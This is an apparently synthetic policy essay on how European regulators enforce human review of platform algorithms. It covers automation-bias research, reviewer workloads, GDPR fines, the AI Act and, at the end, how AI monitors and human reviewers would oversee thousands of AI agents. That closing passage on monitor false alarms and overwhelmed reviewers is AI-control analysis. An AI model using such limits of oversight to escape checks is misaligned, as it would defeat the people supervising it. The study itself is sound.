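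University of Washington researchers found a much stronger influence in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, with simulated AI advice in some cases. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of all groups at equal rates. When the advice favoured candidates of a particular race, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models in personnel work, cites the finding about biased advice and recommends that employers evaluate such software before using it.

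The tasks probably explain much of the difference between 55% and 90%. The Washington researchers matched the quality of the résumés, so the advice could act as a tie-breaker. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and many had firm views on what mattered. Neither percentage shows how often people follow software in general, so an enforcer cannot assume that a platform's reviewers follow nearly every flag.

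### When people improve on the software

The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from a real office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect see a score that predicts the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had other information, including what the caller had told them.

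Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both where people had outperformed the software, but tended to be less accurate than the software alone where the software had been better. A platform's reviewer should therefore add most when they have information the software lacks, such as the courier's account of a missing meal, and little when the case concerns two bookings made within a second of each other.

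Explaining the software's reasoning to reviewers helps less reliably. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right. The order of information can matter more, and results can improve when reviewers record their own view before they see the software's, a technique called cognitive forcing.

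### What a laboratory leaves out

The European professionals were paid a few euros to judge 12 pairs of applicants, whereas a platform's reviewer may judge hundreds of accounts a week for years. In many workplaces the software is right most of the time, and the EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. An experiment with a limited number of cases has to include errors more often than they occur in those workplaces.

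Nobody in the experiment could lose a job for overruling the algorithm too often. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers told Gaudeul and colleagues that they saw their role as representing their employer, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The group was small, but this attitude would matter at a platform that wants reviewers to clear flags quickly.

The researchers also knew how many sums each applicant had done, but in a fraud case a platform may never find out whether the courier stole the meal or the customer lied. Its reviewers therefore get little chance to learn from their mistakes.

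Some of these differences could make real oversight better. A platform can let its reviewers call the courier, and people may take more care when someone's income depends on the result. The experiments show that reviewers can fail even when they know about a bias, but not how often Uber's or Glovo's reviewers fail.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that human oversight policies can do harm even when agencies follow them. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

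Green starts from the view that lawmakers ask for a human because they do not trust the algorithm to decide alone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, but only if it came with a list of concerns about the tool and judges kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

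Human review removes the lawmakers' worry only if reviewers can tell the algorithm's good results from its bad ones, and Green argues that people mostly cannot. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

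This is the most contestable step. Green mentions the Allegheny result and cognitive forcing, and calls it an open question how far oversight can improve. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, at which software is often more accurate than people. A platform that closes an account for fraud, by contrast, is claiming that something has already happened, and the courier may have evidence about it. Green could answer that people struggle to weigh such evidence against a score. Showing reviewers the courier's reply before the score would be a good response to that difficulty, which is only a weak reason for not reading the reply at all.

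Green argues that, because the reviewer does not fix the algorithm, the policy leaves its faults in place while answering the public's objection to it. This risk is greater under Article 22, where a company can escape the ban by adding a reviewer, than under the Platform Work Directive, which requires platforms to evaluate their systems as well as have people review decisions. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy, which tests of accuracy do not measure. A courier may reasonably want a person to hear them out even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

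His last step concerns blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Glovo also blamed human error for the message to Sebastian Galassi's account, which its system had sent automatically. Data protection fines fall on the company, and the Directive protects reviewers from discipline for overruling software, but neither rule stops a company from blaming an employee in public.

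Green opposes leaving decisions to software and wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm. Platforms have no democratic body to approve their software. The closest equivalent is the Directive's evaluation with workers' representatives, which can take place up to two years after a system starts making decisions.

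### How regulators turned the findings into criteria

The EDPS accepts much of this evidence but still regards oversight as useful. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The system must let the reviewer intervene, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to protect the people affected. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, failed the last condition because, although staff could overrule the notices, managers set targets that rewarded volume.

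The EDPS also says that if reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is automated. But it is cautious about agreement rates. In 95% of cases, Spanish police followed a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which may reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgement. The report gives no legal interpretation, and the EDPS does not supervise platforms.

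The Dutch authority does supervise Uber, so its guidance of 23 July 2025 matters more here. It has four parts:

- **People:** reviewers consider all relevant factors, including ones the software leaves out, and understand how it works.
- **Technology and design:** the screen presents data clearly and in context, and does not push reviewers towards the software's answer.
- **Process:** reviewers come in at a suitable point, with a manageable workload and genuine authority to overrule.
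- **Governance:** the organisation has written policies, trains its reviewers and monitors the results, including how often they overrule the software.

Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes the authority's guidance as a set of requirements, while the Dutch government's notice, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), describes it as examples and questions that help organisations. Several respondents to the consultation had asked about the document's legal status, according to the authority's summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). A platform would be unwise to treat the guidance as optional, since the authority has cited it in a letter asking the Dutch tax administration for a plan on automated risk selection, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een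 plan te maken*.

The March draft includes more detailed questions, such as how many cases reviewers handle each day and whether they have a minimum to meet. It sets no minimum time per case because that depends on the decision. In one example, a delivery service's software selects complaints by the customer's rating, and a person then checks whether each complaint is specific or may be an attempt to harass the courier.

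### A reviewer with 200 flags a day

Suppose Ana reviews fraud flags for a delivery platform and has to clear 200 a day. An eight-hour shift with an hour of breaks and meetings leaves 420 minutes, or just over two minutes per flag. If 20 complicated flags take ten minutes each, she has about 73 seconds for each of the others.

The reviewer's screen shows a red risk score first, then the courier's route and order history. She can confirm a flag with one click, but to dismiss it she has to write a reason and get a supervisor's approval. She cannot contact the courier. The platform's written policy lets her overrule the software, and the platform counts how often she does so. It gave her two days of training.

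Ana's review fails on people because she sees only the information the software has already used. It fails on design because she sees the score first, in a colour that suggests guilt. It fails on process because her workload leaves too little time for any case that needs thought, and her authority is weak in practice because confirming is much easier than dismissing. The platform does best on governance, where it could show an inspector a policy, a training record and a monthly override rate, which are also the easiest things to produce.

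Suppose 20 of the 200 flags are wrong. If Ana notices ten of them but has time to dismiss only five, 15 couriers a day wrongly lose their accounts. Better training might help her notice 16 and, at the same rate, dismiss eight. Dropping the approval step could let her dismiss all ten she already notices. With both changes, she would dismiss 16. Giving every flag ten minutes would take 2,000 minutes a day, or five reviewers instead of one, so a platform might prefer to improve the training.

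### What an inspector could verify from logs

Logs would reveal some of Ana's problems quickly, but others would need different evidence.

| Criterion | What logs can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Cases per shift and seconds spent on each | Whether the reviewer was reading or waiting |
| Information | Which records the reviewer opened, and whether the score came first | Whether the reviewer understood them |
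| Authority | How often reviewers overrule, and how often supervisors refuse approval | Whether reviewers hold back out of fear |
| Competence | How reviewers respond to planted errors | How well they judge cases with no known answer |
| Intentions | Very little | Whether targets or bonuses reward confirming flags |

These records first have to exist. In the Foodinho file, an operator's email address beside a closure could prove only that someone had pressed a button. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests recording every override, measuring reaction times, capping the workload per shift and auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, but an inspector could ask a platform for the same data.

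Reviewers may stop overruling the algorithm when they know their overrides are recorded, as the Polish job centres found. The AP draft acknowledges this effect. An inspector could reduce it by examining confirmed flags as closely as dismissed ones, so that confirming a flag is no longer the safe choice.

The most direct test is to plant errors, which both regulators suggest and the Dutch draft compares to mystery shopping. The platform would add invented accounts with obviously false flags to the normal queue, so that no real courier could lose work. If Ana confirms these flags, the inspector still does not know whether she missed the errors or was afraid to dismiss them. The inspector could then show her similar cases away from her desk, without a quota or supervisor. If she spots the errors there, the platform needs to change her working conditions rather than her training.

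## What official figures show about staff, delay and fines collected

Authorities need staff who understand databases to plant false flags in a platform's queue or read its logs, and European authorities find such people hard to hire. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed 70 officials at data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. Several said they compete with private companies for lawyers and IT specialists. Some added that public recruitment competitions mostly attract generalists, whom the authority then has to train on the job. Interviewees also said they had difficulty assessing electronic evidence. The second Foodinho case depended partly on one condition in a database query, which a generalist could easily have missed.

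### Staff and budgets

Portugal's data protection authority has 36 staff for about 10.6 million people, or one for every 295,000. PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025* cites privacy lawyer Diogo Duarte's calculations for other countries, which show one staff member per 260,000 people in Spain, 280,000 in France, 443,000 in Italy and 657,000 in Romania. Austria's authority had 53 employees and 19 interns for 9 million people in 2024, according to noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*. The interns have to leave after 12 months, and the authority cannot replace most of them because of a further budget cut in 2026. noyb, a privacy group that brings many complaints itself, has taken the matter to the European Commission.

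An authority's staff numbers predict its enforcement less well than one might expect. Italy's authority has fewer staff per inhabitant than Portugal's, yet it examined human review at Glovo more closely than any other authority is known to have done at any platform. Ireland's authority had grown from 213 staff in early 2024 to 251 (Euronews, 2025), which is about one for every 21,500 inhabitants. But it supervises companies such as Meta and TikTok, whose users live all over Europe, so the Irish population is a poor measure of its workload. The same is true to a lesser extent of the Dutch authority, which supervises Uber's treatment of drivers in every EU country.

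*5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) puts the combined budget of the authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €326.7 million in 2022. Uber took in that amount about every four days that year.

More money does not quickly lead to more fines. The Dutch data protection authority's budget rose by 62% in four years and stood at almost €37 million in 2023, but noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) found no significant increase in fines and blamed a lack of political will. That judgement now looks weak, because the authority was investigating Uber during those years and issued its two largest fines on the company only in 2024 and 2026. Annual fines are a poor measure of how an authority uses its budget when one case takes five years.

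The authorities still consider their resources too small. In January, discussing the supervision of police data, the EDPB (2026) wrote that most of them had too little money and staff. FRA's interviewees had made the same complaint about the GDPR as a whole.

The Board tries to make up for scarce expertise by paying outside experts to write tools and training material. In October 2025, it also held a training camp on auditing AI for 50 participants from 24 countries. In July 2026, it announced that authorities that receive complaints would share resources with the lead authority where useful (EDPB, 2026), as the CNIL had already done for the Dutch authority in the Uber case. A permanent arrangement would make the one-stop shop less dependent on a single country's budget.

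The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, has long used a benchmark of one labour inspector per 10,000 workers in industrialised countries. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to a figure that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, so the benchmark would imply 4,300 inspectors for platforms alone. The need is lower if many of these people take only an occasional job. The benchmark also doesn't account for inspectors' skills, and someone who is excellent at checking scaffolding or payslips may never have seen a deactivation log.

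### Complaints and time to decision

The GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint, including trivial ones, within a reasonable time. Some of FRA's interviewees said this left their authority unable to open investigations on its own initiative. Austria's authority plans to concentrate on complaints for the same reason, according to EDRi's *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA*. This seriously weakens enforcement of human oversight duties, because workers rarely know enough to complain about a missing human review.

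Ireland's Data Protection Commission is receiving cases faster than it concludes them. It received 11,091 new cases in 2024 and resolved 10,510. In 2025 it received 16,160 and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Although it concluded 12% more cases than in 2024, the number of unfinished cases grew by about 4,400, compared with about 600 the year before.

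Own-initiative work need not be expensive. The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), its annual report for 2025, describes a joint check in which 32 authorities looked at how organisations handle requests to erase data, and 764 organisations responded. The Board picks one subject a year, and chose the right of access for 2024 and transparency for 2026. In a similar exercise on Article 22, regulators could ask platforms how many accounts they closed, how many of those closures had a named reviewer and how long each review took. Platforms could give false answers, but these are easier to punish than a vague privacy notice, and inspectors could start with the platforms that reported unusual figures.

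Decisions take a long time even in small cases. Austrian law gives the authority six months to decide, but most proceedings take significantly longer and many last years. The administrative court may then need years more. In December 2025, the Irish authority fined the University of Limerick €98,000 in an inquiry whose file number suggests that it began in July 2019. The Italian authority was faster, issuing the second Foodinho fine 25 months after Galassi's death.

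Authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and issued 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop, so the system as a whole does not seem to have stalled. They also settled every disagreement without a binding vote of the Board, which the Board presents as progress in building consensus. That may be right, but there would also have been no binding votes if authorities had stopped objecting to weak draft decisions.

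### Four states met the deadline

The Platform Work Directive was meant to close several of the gaps in Article 22, but only four of the 27 EU states had written it into their law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, EUobserver, 3 December 2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

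*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's regional governments, had to call on the federal government shortly before the deadline to present a draft law. France's labour minister had conceded that the country would be late. Unions warn that some governments also plan to use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

If a state is late in transposing the directive, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, but they cannot use the directive to create a new ban. Couriers in Berlin therefore still depend on Article 22, while those in Milan should benefit from the directive's stricter rule on closing accounts.

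On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If a state does not, the Commission can open infringement proceedings. It sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can finally take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. If the state has not reported any law transposing the directive, the Commission can ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both the first time it brings the case to court.

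The Court does fine states that transpose directives late, but the fines take years to arrive. In March 2025, it ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers, more than three years after the deadline of December 2021. Spain had to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day over a directive on parental and carers' leave, Belgium €2.4 million and Ireland €1.5 million. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Commission estimate that the misclassification of platform workers costs public budgets up to €4 billion a year in taxes and contributions. If a loss of that size has not made finance ministries act faster, a fine of a few million euros three years from now probably won't either.

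### Fines imposed, final and collected

Authorities announce a fine in a press release when they impose it. The fine becomes final if the company does not appeal, or once it can no longer do so. The amounts imposed, made final and collected by the state can differ greatly.

The Board's annual report puts the fines imposed across the European Economic Area in 2025 at €1,145,760,374, but its country figures add up to €1,160,958,216. The difference is almost exactly Poland's total, so the lower figure may leave Poland out. Ireland and France account for about 88% of the money, and nearly all of Ireland's share is a single €530 million fine on TikTok. France's total may include fines under other privacy laws, since DLA Piper (2026) warns that French GDPR fines cannot always be separated out. The Netherlands imposed four fines worth €1.2 million, and Italy 190 worth €15 million. Slovakia imposed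 the most fines of any country, 542, averaging €865 each.

No such table exists in the report for final or collected fines. The best public record is the Irish authority's own list, which matters because Ireland has imposed more than half of all GDPR fines by value. On 20 April 2026, the Data Protection Commission listed €4.04 billion in fines since 2020. Their status was as follows:

| Status | Amount | Share of total |
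|---|---|---|
| Under appeal | €4,018.1 million | 99.5% |
| Not appealed, awaiting court confirmation | €0.1 million | under 0.01% |
| Collected | €20.1 million | 0.5% |

Irish law explains much of this. No fine is payable until a court confirms it, even if the organisation accepts it, and the authority cannot collect a fine during an appeal. Of the €20.1 million collected, €17 million came from one fine on Meta. The other 20 fines totalled about €3 million, and those who paid them include a credit union, a county council and the state's child and family agency. WhatsApp has been fighting a €225 million fine since August 2021. In February 2026, the EU's highest court ruled on whether WhatsApp was entitled to bring a related challenge.

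### Where the 40% estimate comes from

In 2026 several outlets reported that close to 40% of all announced GDPR fines were ones that courts had annulled or companies were contesting. The figure comes from Alliance Risk, which published it on 29 May. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) calls the firm a cyber risk adviser, while CSO Online (2026) calls it an insurance brokerage. Either kind of business could gain from publicity about regulatory risk, though this estimate makes the risk look smaller.

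Alliance Risk counted about €2.85 billion in fines that had been annulled or were under appeal, or 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines since 2018. Two annulled fines made up €761 million of this, and four Irish fines under appeal made up about €2.09 billion. DLA Piper had published the same €7.1 billion total in January.

Alliance Risk greatly understated the value of fines under appeal. The Irish list alone has €4.02 billion under appeal, nearly twice its figure. With that amount and the same two annulments, the share of fines by value that are annulled or under appeal rises to about 67%. Adding Uber's challenges to its 2023 and 2024 fines brings it to roughly 72%, excluding the August 2026 fine. The €7.1 billion total is approximate, because Alliance Risk relied mainly on a public tracker that misses many cases. CMS (2026), the law firm that runs the tracker, had recorded 2,685 fines in eight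 years, whereas the Board's table lists 2,161 for 2025 alone. Most of the missing fines are probably small and would barely change the percentage.

"Annulled or under challenge" also combines two very different outcomes. Courts had annulled about 11% of the total, and the rest was undecided. The few large cases that courts have decided went in different directions:

- In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. It confirmed most of the breaches, according to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026), but the regulator had skipped two required analyses, including whether Amazon had been at fault.
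- In the same month, a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI because the case belonged to the Irish authority once OpenAI had set up a subsidiary there.
- A Berlin court largely overturned a €14.5 million fine on the landlord Deutsche Wohnen over tenant data it held in 2018 and 2019, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landgericht Berlin I hebt DSGVO-Millionen-Bußgeld weitgehend auf* (2026). The firm represented the company.
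- France's highest administrative court upheld a €40 million fine on the advertising company Criteo, but cut the CNIL's fine on Amazon's French warehouses from €32 million to €15 million.

If we include Foodinho's €2.6 million fine, which became final, and count the Berlin fine as lost, about 7% of the total amount fined in these six cases survived. Without Amazon's Luxembourg fine, the share is 55%. Six prominent cases are too few to predict what will happen to Uber. Luxembourg's regulator could still fine Amazon again.

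The Rome judgment is especially relevant to platforms. Foodinho had also argued that its case belonged to another country's authority, but it gave up the chance to test that argument in court when it chose to pay half its fine.

### What a fine costs in advance

A company that considers breaking a rule does not yet know whether anyone will fine it. Economists describe the cost it should expect with a simple formula:

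expected cost = *p* × *F* × *s* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *p* is the probability of a fine, *F* its amount, *s* the share that survives appeal, *r* the yearly discount rate and *t* the number of years until the company pays. The fine is discounted because the company can invest the money in the meantime.

For Uber, *F* is €825 million, about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover. Suppose that Uber pays in 2030, ten years after the midpoint of the period in which it broke the law, and that its discount rate is 8% a year. Suppose also that it ends up paying half of the fine, which is little more than a guess based on the cases above.

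The probability of a fine is the hardest figure to estimate. Between 2018 and 2023, only 1.3% of cases before European authorities ended in a fine, and 0.03% of cases before the Dutch authority, according to noyb's analysis of official statistics. These cases include complaints with no merit, which makes a fine look less likely than it is for a real offender. They also leave out breaches that nobody reported, which makes a fine look more likely than it is. A large platform with organised drivers surely faces a higher risk than the average case, so the table also includes probabilities of 25% and 50%.

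| Scenario | Probability of a fine | Share surviving | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk as the average case | 1.3% | 50% | €2.5 million |
| Large platform, organised drivers | 25% | 50% | €48 million |
| Large platform, strong authority, failed appeal | 50% | 100% | €191 million |

In the middle scenario, a fine of €825 million shrinks to €48 million, or between nine and ten hours of Uber's 2025 turnover. Halving the delay to five years would raise this to €70 million, while imposing the legal maximum of 4% of turnover would raise it to about €103 million. The probability of detection could rise much further, so authorities would generally gain more from finding more breaches than from increasing the fines for those they already find.

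The formula overstates the benefit of delay for a growing company, because the maximum fine rises with its turnover. Uber's turnover rose by about 14% a year between 2022 and 2025, faster than the 8% discount rate. Delay clearly benefits such a company only during an appeal, after the authority has fixed the amount.

### What 60,230 reviews would have cost

Whether €48 million is enough to deter depends on what the company saves by breaking the law. That saving can be roughly estimated for Foodinho, which recorded 60,230 blocks and deactivations in 2022. If a reviewer on €25 an hour had spent 15 minutes on each, reviewing them would have taken 15,058 hours, about a year's work for nine full-time employees. It would have cost €376,000, or €6.25 per decision and around €10 per active courier.

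The €5 million fine would have paid for 13 years of such reviews, and the €2.5 million that Foodinho owed after the discount would have paid for more than six. On these figures, skipping the reviews cost Foodinho more than doing them would have. But the second inquiry began because a courier died, and Foodinho could not have known in 2022 that it would be fined again. If each fine costs €2.5 million, reviews are cheaper only when the chance of a fine is above 15% a year.

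The fine also covered many other breaches. If the authority had divided it equally among all the breaches, the missing safeguards would account for at most about €400,000 before the discount, roughly the cost of one year's reviews. The equal split is only an illustration, but it shows how much the comparison depends on what one counts.

The cost estimate could be too high or too low. Many of the blocks would have cost less to review, because an expired licence takes less than 15 minutes to check. But €25 an hour leaves out managers, software changes and any money lost to fraud while a case waits. The estimate also covers only blocks and deactivations, and reviewing every order the algorithm assigns would cost more.

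Even so, wages alone are a weak explanation for the lack of review. Even the lowest estimate of Uber's expected cost, €2.5 million, would pay for about 400,000 reviews at €6.25 each. Reviewing the 126 removals for low ratings that Uber reported for 2021 would have cost less than €800.

Something else must have mattered more. Careful records of how staff judge couriers can also serve as evidence of employment, which exposes a platform to far larger claims, as happened to Glovo in Spain. Speed may have mattered too, since software can stop a suspected fraudster within seconds. Foodinho also did not fully understand its own software, and nobody there may ever have done the calculation.

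### Too low to deter, or too unpredictable to be fair?

Privacy campaigners complain that penalties are too small and too late. The record supports them on delay. Ireland has collected half a percent of the fines it has imposed, and the French complaint has not yet led to a final fine on Uber. Many cases also end without a fine. According to *5 years GDPR crisis*, 64% of the 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases by late 2022 were reprimands.

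The complaint that fines are too small is less convincing. The fines on Uber and Foodinho were large compared with the cost of a 15-minute review. Fines may also influence companies that never receive one. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67% said a fine on their own company would push its leaders towards compliance, and 62% said the same of fines on other companies. The respondents advise on compliance and may overrate its influence, but they also know how their managers react.

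Companies and some lawyers object that fines are unpredictable and disproportionate. A critic writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum thought the €15 million fine on OpenAI was hard to justify beside the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, which had collected images of people's faces on a mass scale, but accepted that the findings against OpenAI were difficult to contest.

There is good evidence that fines are unpredictable. A Danish court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for keeping customer data too long. A higher court raised the fine fifteenfold, to €200,700, because it based it on the turnover of the whole corporate group. A company's chance of being fined also varies by country. Slovakia's authority imposed fines in 6.84% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, more than 200 times the Dutch rate.

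It is harder to establish from the court record that the fines were disproportionate. Judges in Luxembourg and Rome annulled fines because the regulator had left out a step or lacked jurisdiction, without ruling that the amounts were too high. A Milan judge called Foodinho's first fine excessive, but Italy's highest court set that judgment aside. Outsiders cannot properly judge whether Uber's fine was proportionate until the Dutch authority publishes its calculation.

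The two criticisms can be reconciled. A 50% chance of a €100 million fine and a 5% chance of a €1 billion fine have the same expected cost, but a company can plan for the likelier fine and will be tempted to ignore the rarer one until it is fined. European enforcement against large platforms is closer to the rare, large fine. Spain is closer to the likelier, smaller one, with 324 fines in 2025 that averaged about €140,000. Those totals don't show whether Spanish platforms review their deactivations any better.

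## What the record predicts for oversight of more advanced AI

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, also requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include software that helps to hire, promote or dismiss people, allocates tasks based on a worker's behaviour, or monitors performance, so the category covers much of what Uber and Glovo do with drivers and couriers. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. The platform cases show what happened when authorities enforced an earlier oversight duty against well-funded companies, and they may help predict how the new duties will fare.

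### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it while it runs can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. GlovoApp23 would probably count as a provider because it supplies Glovo's platform.

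Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Foodinho would be a deployer, while Uber would probably be both provider and deployer.

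Neither article requires a person to look at each dismissal. One trained employee could supervise software that closes thousands of accounts, so a courier who wants a human to decide their own case must still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive. Unlike the Directive, Article 26 does not protect reviewers who overrule the software.

Under the European law, a provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for instance if it only prepares a file for someone else to assess. New York's hiring law has a similar exemption, but the European one is narrower because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring couriers on their conduct is profiling.

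National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks the safety of toys and machines, enforce both articles. Each of the 27 states had to name at least one by 2 August 2025, and many missed that date. Difficulty in setting up national governance was among the problems that led the EU to amend the Act in 2026, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's overview of the timetable. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching either article is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Uber that would be about €1.3 billion.

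The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a platform could argue in 2028 that the law does not cover its old scoring software.

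Technical standards are late too. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendment more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only gained time. That seems fair on the substance, although the extra time will help if authorities use it to hire staff.

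### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second set of changes, to the GDPR. Article 22 currently bans companies from making decisions by software alone, with three exceptions. The proposal would rewrite it as a list of those three cases in which companies may do so, and a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition.

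A platform that can lawfully automate decisions would have a simpler defence, because it would have less need to argue that people were involved. It might also employ fewer people just to click "confirm". But workers would then depend on review after the decision, which they have to request, and many people do not know they can. The change would matter less for Italian couriers, because the Italian authority has already accepted the contract exception for Glovo. It would also matter less for account closures wherever the Platform Work Directive is in national law, but warehouse workers and job applicants have no similar protection.

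The proposal has met resistance from governments. The presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, circulated a compromise text dated 20 February 2026. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the text appears to drop some of the proposed changes, including the one to the structure of Article 22. The member states were due to vote on 29 June but postponed the vote because they disagreed about the content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The European Parliament must also agree before the proposal can become law.

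### The argument from platforms to advanced AI

A pessimist can put the argument in four premises:

1. Authorities much like those that supervised platforms will supervise advanced AI.
2. They will again have to prove what people inside a company did.
3. The company will again write most of the evidence.
4. The people who review the AI will again lack time and information.

If all four hold, regulators enforcing oversight duties for advanced AI will probably detect few breaches, face long delays and secure hardly any sanctions that stand within five years.

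The authorities are most similar for AI at work. National bodies will enforce Articles 14 and 26 with national budgets. The Act requires them to have permanent staff who understand AI in depth, but AI companies compete for the same specialists. Critics of strict regulation also expect the enforcers to matter more than the text of the law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warned that data protection authorities would read any new exemptions as narrowly as they read the old ones.

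The similarity is weaker for the most capable models. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, and the 2026 amendment expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A case against a model developer therefore does not have to go through the one-stop shop. The AI Office has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026, so how quickly it will use that power is unknown.

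Regulators need to prove conduct under Article 26, but not under Article 14. Article 14 covers design, which an inspector can test at the screen by checking whether the reviewer can reverse the output, and the provider has to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. Article 26 covers whether the people in charge are competent and really have authority, which raises the same difficulty as Uber's risk team in Kraków. A company could pass the design test with a working override button that its reviewers are afraid to use.

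The premise that companies write the evidence of their own compliance is the best supported of the four. Providers of most high-risk systems, including those for employment, assess their own compliance without an outside certifier. Companies also take part in the committees that write the standards. The law presumes that systems meeting those standards comply, which formalizes the deference to companies' own procedures that Lauren Edelman described.

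A milder version of the same problem appears at the laboratories. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but was the more reassuring way to report it, and readers could learn this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

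Reviewers' shortage of time and information will probably get worse with more advanced AI. A platform's reviewer already has too many flags to check, but each flag concerns a person who can answer questions. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may take thousands of steps without anyone asking about each one.

### How many reviewers a thousand agents would need

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents around the clock, and each takes two actions a minute, such as editing a file or sending a request. Together they take 2.88 million actions a day. At 200 reviews a day, the pace Ana kept in the earlier example, the company would need 14,400 reviewers to check them all.

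So the company uses another AI system as a monitor and has people review only the actions it flags. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it produces about 2,880 false alarms a day, enough to occupy 15 reviewers. If ten actions a day are harmful and the monitor catches nine, about one flag in 320 is real. Each reviewer would see a real case roughly every day and a half.

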